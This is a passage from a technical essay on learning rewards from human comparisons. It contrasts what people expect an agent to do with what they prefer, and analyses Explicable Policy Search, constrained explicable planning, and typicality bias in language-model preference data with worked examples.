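For training a policy, the average may be good enough. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues' *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) uses the term S′-redistribution for a change that moves reward between possible next states while keeping the average for each state and action. Such a change does not alter the average return of any policy. However, the average depends on how often the outcomes actually occur. If the robot gets stuck half the time and the owner still believes it gets stuck 5 per cent of the time, the average falls to −1.52. The average has changed although the owner's beliefs have not, so $u$ no longer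 describes the owner alone. If the owner takes the robot to a house with a different rug, the designer may have to fit $u$ again.

The starting state causes a similar problem. Gong and Zhang's proof drops $\rho(s_0)$, which is harmless when both clips begin in the same situation. But if one clip begins with the robot out on the floor at three in the morning and shows it returning to its dock, the owner may reject it because they did not expect the robot to be out at all. The fit would then wrongly lower the score for docking.

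Even with none of these problems, a limited set of answers does not determine every score. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) shows this for a method that learns a policy directly from preference comparisons, without fitting a reward function. Suppose the owner compares noon runs with evening runs and picks noon nine times out of ten, but never sees a run at three in the morning. Probabilities of 0.9 for noon, 0.1 for the evening and 0 for three in the morning fit these answers perfectly. So do 0.09, 0.01 and 0.9, which would make the run at three in the morning the most expected.

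Their method avoids the free constant because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1, and adding a constant to their logarithms would break this rule. A designer could impose a similar rule on $u$ by letting it depend on the next state and requiring $\exp(u)$ to add up to 1 over all combinations of action and next state.

### From an expected policy to an advantage

The derivation of $u$ does not depend on where the expected policy comes from. To connect $u$ with preferences, we need to explain why the person expects those actions. Gong and Zhang assume that the person expects the agent to be noisily rational, choosing good actions most of the time and making small mistakes more often than large ones.

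Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning produces policies of this kind. The agent maximises its average return plus a bonus for varying its actions, and a temperature $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Hejna and colleagues use a result of Brian Ziebart's from 2010, that the best policy under this objective satisfies

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{A^*(s,a)}{\alpha}.$$

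Here $A^*$ is the soft advantage. Like the ordinary advantage, it is the difference $Q - V$, but both values now include the bonus for variety. In a state with only two possible actions, the soft value is

$$V = \alpha \log\big(e^{Q_1/\alpha} + e^{Q_2/\alpha}\big).$$

Suppose the owner thinks a noon run is worth 5.0 points to the robot and an evening run 2.8, with $\alpha = 1$. Then $V$ is 5.1, and the soft advantages are −0.1 for noon and −2.3 for the evening. Their exponentials, 0.9 and 0.1, are the probabilities the owner gives to the two runs. If the owner thought the robot was more erratic, with $\alpha = 2$, they would expect the noon run with probability 0.75.

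Hejna and colleagues apply the same equation to preferences. They assume that a person prefers the segment with the higher total advantage, calculated from the person's own reward function. Replacing each advantage with $\alpha \log \pi^*$ gives

$$P[\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-] = \frac{\exp \sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\exp \sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) + \exp \sum_{\sigma^-} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

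Researchers can then adjust a policy until it predicts the answers. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) objects that this approach treats the optimal advantage as negative regret, although regret also depends on the policy that produced the clip. The objection concerns how people form preferences and doesn't affect the equation between the advantage and the log policy.

Still, a log policy can look like an advantage without anyone having the corresponding aim. Hejna and colleagues prove that any policy that gives every action some probability is optimal for some reward function, and $\alpha \log \pi$ itself is one such function. Suppose an owner expects a noon run only because the timer has always started the robot at noon. The owner's answers will therefore fit a robot whose reward favours running at noon, and more answers would not reveal the mistake.

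### When the two kinds of comparison agree

Leaving out discounting, the scores behind the two kinds of answer are

$$\text{expectation: } \sum_t \Big[\log T_H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) + \frac{A_H(s_t, a_t)}{\alpha}\Big], \qquad \text{preference: } \sum_t A(s_t, a_t).$$

$A_H$ is the advantage according to the aim and dynamics the person ascribes to the agent. $A$ is the advantage according to the person's own reward function and the true dynamics, which is what a designer would like to learn from preference answers. Dividing by $\alpha$ changes only the scale. In general, the two scores agree about every pair of clips only if the person ascribes their own reward to the agent, has true beliefs about the dynamics, and finds the outcomes in both clips equally unsurprising.

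The owner who works at home may know exactly what the robot does at noon and in the evening, and neither run need surprise them. The scores for expectation and preference still rank the two runs in opposite orders, because the owner thinks the robot serves someone else's aim and not their own wishes.

Even an owner who thinks the robot serves them may expect it to follow its habits. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses a version of the advantage equation with a penalty for departing from a reference policy $\mu$, which makes the log policy $\log \mu + A/\alpha$. If the reference policy is the robot's routine, which favours noon by 36 to 1, and the owner's wishes favour the evening by 4 to 1, then with $\alpha = 1$ the owner should expect noon by 9 to 1. These are the same odds as if they had thought only of the factory setting. Nobody could recover the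 owner's wishes from this answer without knowing how strong the owner thinks the routine is.

**Mistaken beliefs about the world.** A passenger in a self-driving car sees the car in front stop suddenly, but doesn't know that the road is icy. The passenger and the self-driving car have the same aim, with a crash scoring −10 and anything else scoring 0. The passenger thinks braking would prevent a crash 95 per cent of the time and changing lanes 90 per cent of the time. So they value braking at −0.5 and changing lanes at −1.0, and with $\alpha = 1$ they expect the car to brake with probability 0.62. On ice, braking works only 40 per cent of the time, so its true value is −6.0. Changing lanes still works 90 per cent of the time, so it is better by 5 points.

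The passenger would probably also choose braking if asked which manoeuvre they preferred, because they would rely on the same false belief about the road. Both answers would therefore favour the wrong manoeuvre. Asking about preference instead of expectation helps when the person and the agent have different aims, but it does not correct a false belief.

Suppose two one-step clips show the robot heading for its dock from the same place. In the first it crosses the rug, and in the second it happens to get stuck. The robot takes the same action in both, so the advantages are equal and the preference formula predicts an even split. But the expectation score favours the first clip by $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$.

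Real people probably would not split evenly when asked for a preference, since they can see that one robot is stuck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the quality of a decision or how desirable its outcome is, and that training or question design can influence which one they judge. If people judged the outcome, they would favour the first clip on both questions, but for different reasons. Their answers to the two questions would differ for the clip with the open bedroom door, because the extra room makes that clip less expected and more desirable.

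### Whose reward the expectation contains

Gong and Zhang derive the expected policy from the person's own reward function, and their wording also mixes preferences with expectations. They warn that their method may sometimes cause "the user preferences to be ignored". Since the method uses people's expectations, "expectations" would be more accurate than "preferences" here.

The driving study also doesn't clearly separate expectation from preference. The paper says people compare behaviours by how expected they are, but its appendix says participants selected their "preferred behavior" from each pair. If the instructions used that phrase, some answers may reflect preferences instead of expectations.

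In his dissertation, *What Do You Want Me To Do?*, Gong (2022) describes a surrogate reward learned from human feedback as a "biased" version of the person's objectives, distorted by their beliefs about the dynamics. This is fair when the person and the agent share an aim. But the owner who expects a noon run has no objective that it serves, and correcting their beliefs about the dynamics would not make the score reflect a preference for an evening run.

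Gong also notes that if the person's beliefs about the dynamics are accurate and their reward function is the same as the engineered one, his method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. In simulations without false beliefs, the agent behaved as it did when trained on the engineered reward alone.

### Whether the difference matters to an algorithm

Chakraborti and colleagues suggested that the distinction between wanting and expecting might make no difference to an algorithm. This is true of the fitting step, which can use the same network, formula and loss for both. But the fitted function can still represent a different quantity, even when people are only asked for preferences. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) expresses two theories of preference as one general model with one loss. The fitted function is a reward if people judge clips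 by the reward collected in them, and an optimal advantage if they judge by regret.

Mistaking the optimal advantage for the reward need not do much harm. Hejna and colleagues prove that, in the maximum-entropy setting, an agent rewarded with the exact optimal advantage has the same best policy as one given the original reward. This guarantee does not extend to a surrogate reward fitted to a person's expectations, even when the person shares the agent's aim and knows exactly how the world works.

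Suppose such an owner is 95 per cent sure the robot will leave its dock and clean, which is also what they want. When it leaves, it sets off in one of 20 directions at random. Leaving in any particular direction scores $\ln 0.95 + \ln(1/20) = -3.05$. Staying in the dock has a probability of 0.05 and only one outcome, so it scores −3.00. A robot that maximised $u$ on this step would stay in the dock. The log policy alone is higher for leaving (−0.05) than for staying (−3.00).

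Gong and Zhang's training objective corrects for this with a term for the randomness of the world, which adds the 3.0 points back for leaving. A designer who treated $u$ as a preference score would have no reason to add that term. So the difference does affect the algorithm, at the point where the agent uses the scores.

When the person does not ascribe their own aim to the agent, no correction of this kind is enough. Under a general test given by Skalse and colleagues, data can support a task only if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also lead to the same acceptable result. Suppose two neighbours own the same model of robot and have read the same manual, and both expect it to run at noon with probability 0.9. One takes calls at midday and wants it to run in the evening, while the other goes to bed early and wants it to run at noon. They would give the same answers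 to any number of questions about what they expect, so no algorithm could work out from those answers alone which neighbour's robot should run in the evening.

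## Training an agent to weigh expectations against its task

A designer cannot work out an agent's task from people's expectations alone, so Gong and Zhang also give the agent an engineered reward. Their method, Explicable Policy Search, trains the agent to collect that reward without straying too far from the behaviour a person expects.

### The objective

The method looks for the policy that maximises

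$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,T}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \lambda\, D_{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, p_H).$$

The first term is the average return under the engineered reward. In the second, $p_\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that the agent really produces the trajectory $\tau$, and $p_H(\tau)$ is the probability the person gives it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are:

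$$D_{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, p_H) = \sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)\log\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_H(\tau)}$$

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and large when the agent often does things the person thought unlikely. The number $\lambda$ sets how many points of reward the agent should give up to reduce the divergence by 1.

The owner of the cleaning robot expects a noon run with probability 0.9 and an evening run with probability 0.1. The divergence is $\ln(1/0.1) = 2.30$ if the robot always runs in the evening, $\ln(1/0.9) = 0.11$ if it always runs at noon, and 0 if it runs in the evening on one day in ten and at noon on the rest.

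Gong and Zhang first consider scoring a policy by the average probability that the person gives to its trajectories, which would favour a noon run every day. They reject this because they want each behaviour to occur exactly as often as the person's model implies. That makes sense if the owner thinks the robot's timer is erratic. But if 0.9 only describes how sure the owner is, a robot that runs at noon every day would probably surprise them less than one that sometimes runs in the evening to match their doubts.

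### A single decision

Suppose electricity is cheaper in the evening, so the engineered reward gives an evening run 1 point more than a noon run. If the robot has only this one decision to make, the best policy chooses each behaviour $x$ with probability

$$p(x) \propto p_H(x)\, e^{r(x)/\lambda}.$$

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one behaviour to another does not change the objective. This happens when $r(x) - \lambda \log\big(p(x)/p_H(x)\big)$ is the same for every behaviour, which gives the formula.

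With $\lambda = 1$, the odds of an evening run are $(0.1/0.9) \times e = 0.30$, so the robot runs in the evening on 23 per cent of days. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the extra point multiplies the odds by $e^4 = 54.6$ instead of $e$, and the share rises to 86 per cent. The two runs are equally likely when $\lambda$ is 0.46.

The owner would still prefer the evening run four times out of five, but neither term of the objective includes that preference. If electricity were cheaper at noon instead, the robot with $\lambda = 1$ would run in the evening on only 4 per cent of days. The owner's preference affects the result only if the designer includes it in the engineered reward.

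The calculation also assumes that the owner's expectation stays the same. Gong and Zhang assume that a person's mistaken beliefs about the dynamics do not easily change as the person watches the agent, but they acknowledge that this may fail if the person merely lacks information. An owner would soon notice the evening runs. If the designer repeatedly retrained the robot with $\lambda = 1$, each time after the owner's expectation had come to match its actual behaviour, the share of evening runs would rise from 23 per cent to 45, then 69, then 86.

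### The two entropy terms

The designer does not know $p_H$, but can replace it with the surrogate reward $u$ learned from expectation comparisons. The agent then maximises the discounted sum of

$$r(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\Big(u(s_t,a_t) + \mathcal{H}[T(\cdot \mid s_t,a_t)] + \mathcal{H}[\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)]\Big).$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is the average negative log probability, so it is high when many outcomes are about equally likely. Both entropy terms come from the $\log p_\pi$ in the KL divergence. The KL divergence has no discount factor, so discounting $u$ and the entropies along with the reward is an approximation.

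The policy entropy, $\mathcal{H}[\pi]$, is the same bonus for varied actions that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning uses. Without it, and with $\lambda = 1$, the robot in the single-decision example would always run at noon, because noon gains 2.20 points in expectedness and loses only 1 point in reward.

The environment entropy, $\mathcal{H}[T]$, is more unusual, because it rewards the agent for going where the outcomes of its actions are more random. Gong and Zhang explain that the agent's choices matter less in such places, so its trajectories are more likely to match the person's expectations even if its policy does not. This sounds like a reason to seek out chaos, but $u$ contains $\log T_H$, which is low where many outcomes are possible. On average, the two add up to

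$$\mathbb{E}_T[\log T_H] + \mathcal{H}[T] = -D_{KL}(T \,\|\, T_H),$$

which is zero if the person's beliefs are right and negative otherwise. If the robot gets stuck on the rug 5 per cent of the time, as the owner believes, the terms are −0.20 and +0.20 and cancel. If it gets stuck half the time, they are −1.52 and +0.69, which leaves a penalty of 0.83. So the agent has a reason to avoid places where the person is wrong about the world, but no reason to prefer places that are merely unpredictable.

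The cancellation works only if $u$ is on the right scale. Gong and Zhang normalise the learned scores, so in their program the agent may receive too much or too little reward for a random part of the environment. In a deterministic environment, the environment entropy disappears, and Gong points out that the problem then becomes maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with two rewards.

### The training loop

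Training starts with no data and with an untrained policy, dynamics model and surrogate reward. In each round, the agent acts in the environment and the program stores what happens. A neural network learns from this record to predict the next state. It outputs a mean and a spread, from which the program can calculate the environment entropy.

The program then asks for expectation comparisons of segments from the record and refits $u$ to the answers, stopping after a fixed number of questions. Once it has gathered enough experience, it updates the policy on the combined reward with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard maximum-entropy algorithm, and the next round begins.

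### The navigation experiments

Gong and Zhang tested the method in four simulated worlds, each a square seven units wide. The agent starts in the upper left corner and chooses a speed and direction at each step, and random noise disturbs each move. It earns points for progress towards the goal and 100 points for reaching it, and it loses 100 points for falling into a pit.

In the first two worlds, the simulated person wrongly believes that the agent's movements become less reliable near the pit. In the second, the pit sits further down, so the agent can pass it on either side. The other two worlds have an icy route and a sandy route. The person believes that the agent slips on ice and copes well with sand. The agent is in fact good on ice. It easily gets stuck on sand in the third world, while sand only slows it down in the fourth.

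Gong and Zhang compared their method with three others. One is Soft Actor-Critic trained on the engineered reward alone. Another is the method that Christiano and colleagues designed for preferences, but with expectation comparisons as its only source of reward. The third, policy shaping, trains one policy on the engineered reward and one on the expectation comparisons, then multiplies their action probabilities. The table gives average returns over 100 runs, with explicability scores in brackets:

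| World | Explicable Policy Search | Task reward only | Expectations only | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pit | 95.5 (94.9) | 97.5 (92.6) | 74.5 (73.0) | 93.9 (89.2) |
| Pit with two routes | 94.1 (92.1) | 95.7 (91.0) | 23.3 (20.9) | 95.6 (90.7) |
| Ice, and sand that traps the agent | 96.8 (94.7) | 94.5 (91.9) | −50.8 (−50.8) | −178.8 (−181.5) |
| Ice, and sand that slows the agent | 92.4 (92.2) | 93.3 (90.8) | 26.5 (26.5) | 90.1 (90.1) |

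In the first two worlds, the task-only agent took the shortest path past the pit, while the agent trained with Explicable Policy Search detoured around it and lost less than 2 points. In the third world, the Explicable Policy Search agent took the icy route, against the person's expectations, because getting stuck on the sand would have lost it too many points. In the fourth, it took the sandy route, as the person expected, and lost about 1 point.

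It even earned more task reward than the task-only agent in the third world. A fully trained task-only agent should do at least as well on the task as one with a second aim, so this one's training had probably not found the best policy. In separate tests without false beliefs, Gong and Zhang found that the surrogate reward helped the agent learn faster, and it may have helped here too.

The explicability scores are harder to interpret. Gong and Zhang define the score as minus the KL divergence, so it should never be above 0, but most of the scores are around 90. Each of the 16 scores is between 0 and 5 points below the corresponding return, so the scores may include the return. If they do, subtracting it still puts Explicable Policy Search closer to the person's expectations than the task-only agent in every world. But in the two worlds with ice and sand, the expectations-only agent would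 be closer still, so Explicable Policy Search would no longer have the best score.

Policy shaping did well except where the expected route and the best route conflicted, because it combines two finished plans, each of which assumes that the agent will keep following it. Explicable Policy Search combines the rewards before it plans, so it can take account of where its later choices will lead. Gong and Zhang instead explain policy shaping's weakness by noting that if one policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the product is an even split. This does not distinguish the two methods, because the formula for a single decision is also a product and also gives an even split when $\lambda = 0.46$.

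### Treating expectations as the whole reward

The expectations-only agent earned between −50.8 and 74.5, compared with 93.3 to 97.5 for the task-only agent. This gap may not be strong evidence against training on expectation comparisons as if they were preferences. Gong and Zhang attribute the poor results to sparse and delayed rewards, which make it hard to tell from comparisons which steps deserve credit. The standard deviations of the returns also range from 30 to 56 points, and the learned reward was very uncertain in many places.

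The design of the worlds supports their explanation. In three of them, the route the person expects leads to the goal almost as efficiently as the best route. An agent that had learned those expectations accurately would have scored almost as well as the task-only agent, so the scores of 74.5, 23.3 and 26.5 must be due mostly to poor learning. The third world is the only one in which the expected route gets the agent stuck.

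The simulated person also has the same reward function as the agent, and only their beliefs about the dynamics are wrong. So the experiments do not include anyone like the owner who expects noon but wants the evening. A cleaner test would train one agent on such a person's expectation comparisons and another on their preference comparisons, then measure how much reward each agent earns under the person's own reward function. To separate the effect of the question asked from the effect of poor learning, the experimenter could also train agents on the exact scores behind each kind of answer.

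### Driving in sleet

The study with people used a simulated self-driving car on a motorway. When a car in front suddenly slows down, the self-driving car can brake, accelerate, hold its speed or steer left or right. Gong and Zhang chose this scenario because people tend to overestimate how likely familiar events are. Most driving takes place on roads where braking works, so they thought people would expect braking to work on a slippery road too.

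Fifteen people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and one was excluded for failing a check involving a clip of a collision. The participants first rated how much four features of driving mattered to them, on a scale of 1 to 5. The average ratings were 4.57 for distance to the car in front, 3.78 for staying in lane, 3.42 for average speed and 3.28 for speed relative to nearby cars. These ratings became the weights in the engineered reward, so in this study people's stated priorities defined the task.

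The participants then watched a clip of the car braking effectively on a normal road. When told that it was now driving in sleet, 12 of the 14 picked a clip of effective braking as the best match for their expectations. Gong and Zhang take this as confirmation of the bias, but some participants may have relied on the first clip rather than on their experience of driving.

Gong and Zhang trained the surrogate reward on the participants' comparisons of driving clips and set $\lambda$ to 2. In sleet, the task-only agent immediately steered into the next lane. The expectations-only agent braked in its own lane and came dangerously close to the car in front. Explicable Policy Search braked first and then changed lanes. Its average return was 11.0, compared with 11.9 for the task-only agent and 9.6 for the expectations-only agent.

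New participants then watched all three agents and rated each from 1 to 10. Across the 11 valid responses, Explicable Policy Search averaged 7.6, the expectations-only agent 5.9 and the task-only agent 5.0. Gong and Zhang found the difference significant in a one-way analysis of variance ($p = 0.037$).

That test treated the 33 ratings as independent, as its 2 and 30 degrees of freedom show, although each person gave three. A test for repeated ratings would have 2 and 20 degrees of freedom, and could give a stronger or weaker result depending on how similarly each person rated the three agents. The published test also does not show which agents differ. Even if the ratings were independent, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 1.0. The 2.6-point lead over the task-only agent is large compared with that, but the 1.7-point lead over the expectations-only agent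 could easily be due to chance.

The ratings also measured how much people liked the driving, not how well it matched their expectations. People may like a manoeuvre in which the car brakes and then avoids the car in front, whether or not they expected it. *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases*, the 2021 workshop version, claims in its abstract that the method produces "more desirable" behaviour. The ratings fit that claim better than a claim that the behaviour is what people expect.

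Gong and Zhang were surprised that the task-only agent came last, because it followed the priorities that participants had stated. They concluded that the raters also overestimated braking. This is plausible, but the raters were not the people who had stated the priorities, and nobody tested the raters' beliefs about braking. Some raters may have disliked the sudden swerve.

### Limiting how much of the task the agent gives up

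In the single-decision example, the robot gives up 77 per cent of the extra reward when $\lambda$ is 1 and 14 per cent when it is 0.25. The designer cannot tell from $\lambda$ alone how much reward the robot will give up. If the extra reward stands for avoiding an accident, the designer needs a firmer limit on that loss. Gong and Zhang set $\lambda$ by hand to values between 2.0 and 2.8 for the navigation worlds. When they varied it from 0 to 3, the agent's route changed gradually from the task-only route towards the expected one.

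Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2024), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, replace the weight with a constraint. The planner looks for a policy that maximises $V_H^\pi(s)$, the average return according to the person's model of the agent, subject to

$$V_R^\pi(s) \geq \delta\, V_R^*(s) \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

Here $V_R^\pi$ is the policy's average return according to the robot's own model, $V_R^*$ is the highest return possible, and $\delta$ is a number up to 1 that the designer chooses. With $\delta = 0.9$, the robot must achieve at least 90 per cent of the best return in every situation. The formula works only if the best return is positive. If the best return were −10, the robot would have to achieve at least −9, which no policy could do.

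The researchers assume that they already know the person's model, and that the person expects a policy more if its return is higher in that model. The model's reward is the one the person thinks the robot has, so this approach can represent an owner who expects a noon run without wanting one. But it cannot represent someone who expects the robot to repeat an old habit even though they think the habit serves no purpose.

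In one of their examples, a robot hands someone a box. The person expects the robot to put it close to them, but there is a cup in that spot. If the cup is empty, the robot can safely do what the person expects. If it is full of water, knocking it over could cause an electric shock, so the constraint makes the robot put the box further away, even if the person does not know about the water.

The planner first removes every action that would break the limit even if the robot acted optimally afterwards. It then searches the remaining policies in one of two ways. The exact search starts from the best policy for the task and changes one action at a time to an equally good or worse one, abandoning a branch when the policy breaks the limit. Because one policy may be better in some states of the person's model and another in others, the search returns every policy within the limit that no other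 such policy beats across all those states. The greedy search returns only one of these. It starts from the same policy but accepts a change only if it keeps the policy within the limit and does not lower the return in the person's model.

A small grid beside a cliff had 16 states with four possible actions each, which makes about 4.3 billion policies. With $\delta = 0.9$, the exact search examined about 149,000 of them in 90 minutes and found three. The greedy search found one of the three after examining 19 policies in about a second. For larger problems, the researchers grouped similar states and made the robot choose the same action throughout each group.

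The policies were usually compromises between the task and the person's expectations. Beside the cliff, the robot kept away from the edge, but not as far away as the person expected. In a cave with a monster that chases the agent, the best policy for the task collected two coins close to the monster, while the policy the person expected collected a single coin at a safe distance. The constrained agent collected the two coins but took a longer route to keep its distance. In a test with a real robot, a user expected it to put a napkin beside her plate, but a vase was in the way. The robot drove around to reach the plate when $\delta = 0.85$, and moved the vase first when $\delta = 0.80$.

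The planner needs the true dynamics and the person's model in advance. Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, return to learning by trial and error. Their agent solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t u(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) \geq d_0, \quad C_i(\pi) \leq d_i,$$

where $u$ is the surrogate reward, $J$ is the average return under the engineered reward, and each $C_i$ is the average total of a safety cost, such as time spent in a dangerous area. A designer can set the limits $d_0$ and $d_i$ in the same units as the reward and the costs, which is easier than guessing a weight.

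A constraint can produce the same behaviour as a weight. If the cleaning robot had to earn an average of at least 0.86 points while keeping the KL divergence as low as possible, it would run in the evening on 86 per cent of days, as it did with $\lambda = 0.25$. The advantage of a constraint is that the designer can choose the 0.86 directly.

But the new objective leaves out both entropy terms. In the earlier example of a robot that leaves its dock in one of 20 random directions, maximising $u$ alone kept the robot in its dock. A high enough $d_0$ would force it out, but only as often as needed to meet the limit.

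The learning algorithm extends Constrained Policy Optimization, whose standard solution handles one constraint, to handle two. At each update, it approximates the objective and constraints as linear near the current policy and takes the best small step that satisfies both constraints. If the policy already violates a constraint, the update leaves out expectations and only moves the policy back towards the allowed region.

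Hanni and colleagues tested this in a simulation where an agent had to reach a goal. The simulated user thought some boxes in the way were fragile and did not know that other areas were dangerous. The task-only agent pushed a box aside. Explicable Policy Search avoided the boxes but entered the dangerous areas, and Hanni and colleagues' method avoided both. The comparison shows why accounting for danger matters, but it does not fairly compare weights with constraints, because the reward given to Explicable Policy Search did not include the danger. In Gong and Zhang's navigation worlds, the engineered reward did include a penalty for the pit.

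In a second simulation, the user expected the agent to press two buttons on the way to the goal, but the engineered reward penalised moving away from the goal. With a safety limit but no minimum return, the agent pressed both buttons. With a minimum return of 0, it pressed only the nearer one. A version that added the two rewards under the same safety limit also pressed the nearer button, but it wandered and earned less task reward.

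The researchers supplied the surrogate reward themselves in these tests, so the results do not show how well the method works with expectations learned from people's answers. The limits also apply only to averages, so an agent with a low average safety cost can still spend a long time in a dangerous area on an occasional run.

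## When raters judge what is usual instead of what is good

These training methods keep expectations separate from the task reward, so the designer knows whether each answer is about what people expect or what they prefer. If a designer asks people only which of two behaviours is better, some may choose the one that looks normal, and the designer will record that choice as a preference.

### Mixed answers

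The owner of the cleaning robot expects a noon run with probability 0.9, but would pick the evening run over it with probability 0.8. Suppose the designer always asks which run is better, and a share $m$ of the answers report the expectation instead. The probability that an answer favours noon is then

$$P(\text{noon}) = 0.2\,(1-m) + 0.9\,m = 0.2 + 0.7\,m.$$

The learned reward favours noon once this passes one half, which happens when $m$ exceeds 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Smaller shares make the preference for the evening look weaker than it is:

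| Share of expectation answers | Answers for noon | Evening's lead in the learned score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 27% | 0.99 |
| 25% | 37.5% | 0.51 |
| 43% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 55% | −0.20 |

A weakened preference can change what the robot does. If the designer adds 1 point for running at noon, when the solar panels are producing power, the owner's real preference of 1.39 outweighs it. But if 10 per cent of the answers in the data are expectation answers, the learned preference is only 0.99, so the robot runs at noon.

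The 43 per cent figure also depends on the owner giving expectation answers in proportion to their belief. If the owner instead says "noon" every time they answer the wrong question, $P(\text{noon})$ is $0.2 + 0.8m$, and the learned reward reverses when $m$ reaches 37.5 per cent.

Careless answers do less damage. If a share $m$ of the answers were coin flips, noon would get $0.2 + 0.3m$ of the total, which never exceeds one half. Christiano and colleagues made an allowance for random answers, but this kind of allowance does not protect against answers that are all biased in the same direction.

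Collecting more answers doesn't help either. With $m$ at one half and 100 answers, there is about a 13 per cent chance that most of the answers favour the evening. With 10,000 answers that chance is practically zero, so the extra data only makes it more likely that the robot will interrupt the owner's calls. Testing the reward on fresh answers from the same owner would not reveal the problem, because the same share of those answers would report what the owner expects, not what they prefer.

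A designer who knew $m$ could correct for the mixture. If 55 per cent of all answers favour noon, and half of all answers report expectations, 90 per cent of which favour noon, then the preference for noon is $(0.55 - 0.9 \times 0.5)/0.5 = 0.2$, which is correct. The estimate of $m$ need not be very good, since any value above 12.5 per cent would rank the evening above noon. But the designer would have to ask separately what the owner expects, and estimate how many people swap the two questions.

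### Familiar text

Some of the most direct evidence of a similar problem in real preference data comes from language models, which write text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train a base model to predict vast amounts of existing text, then adjust it to give responses that people rate highly. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters systematically favour familiar text, a tendency it calls typicality bias. It draws on psychological research suggesting that people like things more after seeing them often, and that easily processed text seems truer and better.

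They write the reward behind people's ratings as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $r_{\text{true}}$ is how useful the response really is. The base model gives the response a probability of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which stands for how typical it is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses answer the same prompt.

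To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each response separately for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more typical response had the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. With the first model, a response that was one standard deviation more typical than its rival had a 59 per cent probability of getting the higher rating. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates were lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

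The study is about familiarity and not about expectations of an agent, because the base model's probability measures how much a text resembles other text, and nobody asked these raters what they expected the language model to write. Still, the equation describes another way for an expectation to affect a preference. It makes every answer lean a little towards the usual, whereas in the mixture some answers are pure expectations and the rest are pure preferences.

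If the robot's owner answers in this way, with their expectation in place of the base model's probability, the evening's lead in the score is $1.39 - 2.20\,\alpha$, so noon scores higher when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.63. The designer cannot tell from this one pair of runs which kind of error is present, since 55 per cent of answers for noon could mean that $m$ is 0.5 or that $\alpha$ is 0.72. The estimates from HelpSteer are close to 0.63 only by coincidence, because they measure typicality on a different scale.

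### How the bias narrows what a model writes

When developers adjust a language model to human ratings, they usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model. The solution has the same form as the formula for the robot's single decision, with the base model in place of the owner's expectation and $\beta$ in place of $\lambda$. With the biased reward, the adjusted model's probabilities are

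$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Typicality therefore counts twice. The 1 in $\gamma$ comes from the penalty, which the developers chose, and the $\alpha/\beta$ comes from the raters.

Suppose there are three equally good jokes about coffee, and the base model tells them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent $\gamma$ is 3, and the adjusted model tells them with probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. If the raters had no bias, the probabilities would not change. *Verbalized Sampling* illustrates mode collapse, an extreme loss of variety, with a model that gives the same pun about a mugging all five times it is asked for a coffee joke.

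We cannot tell from the measured values of $\alpha$ how much of this narrowing the raters cause. The estimates of $\alpha$ use the average log probability per token, while the formula for $\gamma$ uses the log probability of the whole response. For a response of 100 tokens, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 on the per-token scale is 0.0057 on the whole-response scale. With $\beta = 0.1$, that makes $\gamma$ 1.06, compared with 6.7 if 0.57 is put straight into the formula. So the data support the direction of the effect better than the claim that it plays a central role.

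*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) agrees that a preference reward can keep the typicality bias even when it is estimated perfectly, and that collecting more preference data does not remove the bias. But it finds that training a model on example texts, without any ratings, can also make the output too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. A narrow range of outputs therefore does not prove that raters judged what is usual instead of what is good.

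### What people mean by "normal"

Psychologists have found similar confusions in judgements about people. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) describes how children between 4 and 13, after learning that one kind of music was common in a group, disapproved of a member who listened to something else and said things like "that's not allowed". Adults from 30 European countries rated questionable behaviours, such as paying cash to avoid taxes, as more justifiable when they also thought them more frequent.

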